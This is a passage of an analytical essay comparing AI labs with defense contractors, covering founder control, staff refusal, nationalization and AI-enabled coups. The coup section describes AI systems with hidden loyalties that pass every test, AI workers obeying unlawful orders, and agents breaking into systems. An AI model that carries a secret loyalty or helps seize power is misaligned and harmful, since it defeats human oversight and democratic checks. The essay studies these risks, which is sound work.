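Popularity gives the labs some independence. A company with many private users has to worry about what they think of its military work, and a government that shut down a popular chatbot would annoy millions of voters. Arms makers rarely attract that much public support or opposition. Anthropic has the fewest users of the three, so it gets the least protection from popularity. Most of its revenue comes from businesses, whose managers may quietly drop a supplier that the government dislikes.

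But reach also gives the labs and the state something to trade. A contractor that wants to change voters' minds about a fighter has to buy advertisements, which voters can recognize as advertisements. A lab answers people's questions about politics, often in private, and keeps records of what they asked. An administration might want favorable answers or access to those records, and a lab might want a contract or looser regulation. The prime contractors never had anything like this to offer. No such bargain has come to light, but one would be harder to detect than Druyun's deal with Boeing, because a slight change in millions of answers leaves no inflated price for an auditor to find. An alliance would therefore be considerably more dangerous with reach, even though reach probably doesn't make one much more likely.

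### Labs that use their own models

An AI lab can use its models to design their successors, win a lawsuit or study a rival's secrets, which a defense company can't do with a fighter jet. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers using AI to build better AI the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed at this.

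A better coding model may help an AI lab build its next model sooner, whereas a better missile doesn't help its maker design missiles any faster. This difference could make the AI industry more concentrated than defense ever was. jhallard gives the small example of xAI's staff, who were writing software with Claude until Anthropic cut off their access. The effect has limits, since the leading labs still keep overtaking each other.

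A lab could also use the model that finds flaws in its own software to find them in a competitor's or a government's. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents show that the ability exists even without an intention to use it. A lab could use a persuasive model to lobby for a law, sending a separate message to every voter.

The public and most officials may not know how powerful the strongest AI models are. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Many employees thought the strongest were too dangerous to release, so withholding them may be the responsible choice, but it leaves a private company with a capability that nobody outside can judge. The Pentagon sets the requirements for a new bomber, pays for its development and has inspectors in the factory. It doesn't commission frontier models, and it may learn what one can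 do only if the lab chooses to tell it.

If a lab shares an unreleased model only with the military or the intelligence agencies, the company and the state hold a secret advantage over everyone else, including Congress. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos while Anthropic was giving it only to selected organizations. The agency had good defensive reasons to want it, but if such arrangements were repeated often enough, they would give officials and labs a shared interest in secrecy. Of all the differences between AI labs and defense contractors, the labs' use of their own models adds most to the danger while the labs still look like ordinary private companies.

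### Founders who keep control

Founders still run several of the leading AI companies, and Anthropic has written this into its structure, whereas Lockheed Martin's founders are long dead and each of its shares has one vote.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that shareholders decide and no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' share, and that each founder keeps a say in how to vote it even after giving away 98% of their ordinary shares. The share follows the public shareholders' vote if a majority of the founders can't agree, and it lapses once fewer than three of the seven have been members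 for 90 days. Until then, four founders who agree can decide most shareholder votes even if every other investor opposes them.

A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the company's board. Three of its four current trustees come from government or national security work: Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who advises the government on defense science. The fourth runs a health charity. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which makes it a weaker check than its power to elect directors suggests.

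Founder control can make a company more willing to refuse the state. Ordinary shareholders might have pressed Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, when Hegseth's boycott threatened billions in revenue. But founder control also leaves an official with very few people to win over. Lockheed Martin's chief executive would have to explain an improper favor to a board and to investors who could replace the board, while a founder with a majority of the votes has less to fear from either.

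Founder control also exists outside AI. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. But if a newspaper's owner or an online shop's founder makes a bad decision alone, the damage is limited in ways it may not be when that person controls a frontier model. Founder control makes an alliance with the state less predictable, because the alliance depends heavily on what a few people believe. It also leaves fewer insiders who could end a bad alliance.

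### Staff who can refuse

Employees are a stronger check on an AI lab than on a defense contractor, at least for now. Google left Project Maven in 2018 because thousands of its staff objected. According to jhallard, a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one, and many of them are so rich that they care more about the company's mission than about another million dollars. California law also lets them join a competitor at once. Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still hadn't regained a place among the top American labs when jhallard was writing.

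The same companies are building systems that could do these researchers' work. A lab whose models conduct most of its research could carry on after a hundred objectors left. In government, an official needs people such as soldiers, analysts and clerks to carry out an unlawful order, and they can refuse, delay or tell a reporter. If software could do their jobs, the official would need far fewer people to cooperate.

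In defense procurement, the company that makes a weapon is separate from the people who decide whether to use it, and each can obstruct the other. A new bomber may need a smaller crew than the old one, but it still needs pilots, mechanics and commanders, and they work for the Air Force, not for Northrop Grumman. An AI model that selects targets or runs an office, by contrast, does part of the user's job, in ways its maker trained into it.

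How soon this matters depends on how reliable the models become. In 2026 labs were still competing fiercely for human researchers, which they wouldn't do if their models could do the same work. Staff still make a close alliance with the state less likely in AI than in defense, but they may have less power by the time an alliance would be most dangerous.

### Will the labs become contractors anyway?

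Dubach uses the defense industry to predict what the labs will become. His best example is Palantir, which built its business on intelligence and military customers and then used that success to sell to private companies.

A company can become deeply involved in defense and still reduce its reliance on the government. The government's share of Palantir's revenue fell from 58.2% in 2021 to 53.7% in 2025 because the company's commercial sales grew faster than its government sales.

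Dubach also points to the labs' growing secrecy. OpenAI published the code for its first GPT model but kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's design in 2023. But OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to hide its methods, and it began doing so years before it had a large Pentagon contract. Other changes fit his argument better. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to defense agencies and contractors, and in February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. These decisions show that the labs became willing to do military work, but not that they need it.

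The economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that a 10% increase in government-funded defense research leads to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry, so military money can expand civilian innovation instead of replacing it. Dubach takes this counterargument seriously, but replies that military money may also change what researchers work on, and that classified results rarely reach anyone else. His concern is fair for Lockheed Martin, but the Pentagon funds too little of the AI labs' research to redirect it in the same way.

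His forecast therefore seems right about how the labs will behave toward the Pentagon but probably wrong about their finances. The labs will build secure facilities, hire staff with security clearances and lobby for contracts, much as the prime contractors do. But they won't earn most of their income from defense contracts unless private demand collapses.

### Nationalization and a single project

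Some people would rather have the state take charge of AI development than rely on a few private firms. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI with general human abilities. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that no startup could protect such a technology from Chinese spies, and that elected leaders should control it rather than a company's chief executive. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

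Aschenbrenner didn't think this required formal government ownership. The labs might "voluntarily" merge their efforts, and their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He saw the defense industry as the model to copy because it combines private engineers with government control.

A single project would have advantages. Labs wouldn't need to race each other, so they could pause for safety work without losing customers. One site is easier to guard than five. A private founder also has no democratic right to decide how a country uses such a powerful technology.

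The defense record gives less reason to expect that the state would supervise a single AI project well. The Pentagon lost track of its F-35 spare parts and had little idea what launches by its monopoly rocket supplier should cost. In both cases it had given up the alternative supplier that could have shown it what was possible. Creating a single AI project would remove all the alternatives at once, along with the rival experts best able to spot a dangerous mistake.

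jhallard argues that the state would also ruin what it was trying to take over, and sets out an imaginary escalation between the Pentagon and Anthropic:

1. The Pentagon obtains an existing model on its own terms, but the model is soon out of date.
2. It gets the latest version, which refuses some military tasks because Anthropic trained it to.
3. It forces Anthropic to produce a version without the refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four crucial researchers leave.
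4. Investors lose confidence, so Anthropic can't pay for the computing power it has promised to buy.
5. The government guarantees the debts in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, and development slows to "the speed of Lockheed Martin."

The government ends up controlling a lab that no longer leads the field. jhallard sees Lockheed Martin as a warning about what state control does to a fast-moving company.

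The scenario is right that nationalization has a weakness: the government can seize computers but can't order people to be inventive. Its prediction has already been partly tested. After the dispute of February 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew nearly fivefold and investors bought a record amount of its stock, so mild coercion didn't start the predicted spiral. However, a court had blocked the harshest measures, and nobody had forced Anthropic to retrain a model.

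The argument also assumes that researchers would resent the work. The Manhattan Project's physicists accepted military secrecy because they feared a German bomb, and AI researchers might accept it too in a war they believed in. If AI takes over most AI research, the government would also lose less when researchers quit. Nationalization would then be easier, and the public would have more reason to fear it.

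### Firms and officials seizing power together

Aschenbrenner worries about private companies holding too much power and jhallard worries about the downsides of government control, while Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry about both in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They think lab leaders, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to use advanced AI to take power illegitimately, even in an established democracy.

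Their argument begins with the fact that nobody can rule alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to administer, and coups often fail because enough of these people refuse. Davidson and his colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. Such systems could do the work without the refusals. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the research organization's summary, lists three sources of risk:

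- AI workers could be loyal only to the leader of an institution and not to its rules. A general could order them to surround a parliament and meet no objection.
- Someone could build in a secret loyalty. A military AI might pass every test and still obey a particular person when it mattered.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest models, and so could plan and act with abilities that nobody else could match.

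In an interview titled *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson described three routes to a coup. Plotters could turn the existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on their power.

A state-aligned oligopoly brings together the people these routes require. A president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election would have legal authority over the armed forces but would need software that will obey an unlawful order. A lab's leader, who has no authority over the forces, could supply that software. If one lab supplies most of the military's AI and its leader relies on the president for protection from regulators, the two have both the means and a reason to cooperate.

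No American prime contractor has helped to overthrow the government, although the primes have been powerful for decades. But no prime has ever had a product that could replace soldiers, so this record is weak evidence that a company with such a product wouldn't conspire with elected officials on that scale. The primes' ordinary misconduct is more informative. Druyun and Boeing's chief financial officer abused a public contract because each could offer the other something, and they hid it from colleagues who would have objected.

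The argument rests on reasoning about future systems. Its central assumption is that armed forces will hand over so much of their work to AI that human refusal no longer matters. They have strong reasons not to, since generals don't want to be replaced, and a rival service or state governor with its own AI could resist. But a military that fears losing to a faster enemy may hand over more than it would like.

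Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons raises the question of who should decide what a military model refuses to do. A model that refuses unlawful orders would hinder a president planning a coup. But if the lab alone decides what the model refuses, its founders gain a power over the armed forces that no arms maker has had. Publishing the rules that a military model follows, and letting people outside both the lab and the Pentagon test for hidden ones, would address both dangers. Buying from several labs would also help, because a plotter would need all of them to cooperate, and any one of them could expose the plot.

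### Does one industry's history prove anything?

All three arguments rely on a single industry in a single country, and one case is not enough to predict that AI labs will follow the primes' path or to estimate how likely that is. The differences in customers, capital and technology would make any estimate even less reliable.

The defense industry is more useful as a collection of smaller cases, such as Carril and Duggan's 97 markets, the launch market before and after SpaceX, and the seven aircraft companies that got into trouble. Comparing them helps identify the conditions that lead to a particular outcome. TransDigm, for example, could overcharge when it was the only maker of a part, the buyer couldn't see its costs and the buyer couldn't wait. Analysts can check whether a particular AI contract meets the same conditions without assuming that labs resemble arms makers in general.

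Other industries can also show whether a lesson is specific to defense. The telephone company AT&T is probably closer to the AI labs than Lockheed Martin is, because it earned most of its money from the public. Dubach notes that at the height of the Cold War a substantial share of the staff at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, worked on government contracts. AT&T also ran a nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing business. The Pentagon urged a settlement that would keep the company together, and the case was settled that way in 1956.

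AT&T won the Pentagon's protection by doing work the Pentagon considered essential, even though it didn't depend on military contracts. That precedent is a better reason than any revenue figure to take the possibility of state-aligned AI labs seriously.

But the settlement also forced AT&T to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, without charge, which helped new companies build the semiconductor industry. In 1981 the Pentagon tried and failed to protect AT&T from a second antitrust suit, and the company broke up three years later. An alliance between a large company and the state can end even after decades if another part of the government is willing and able to oppose it.
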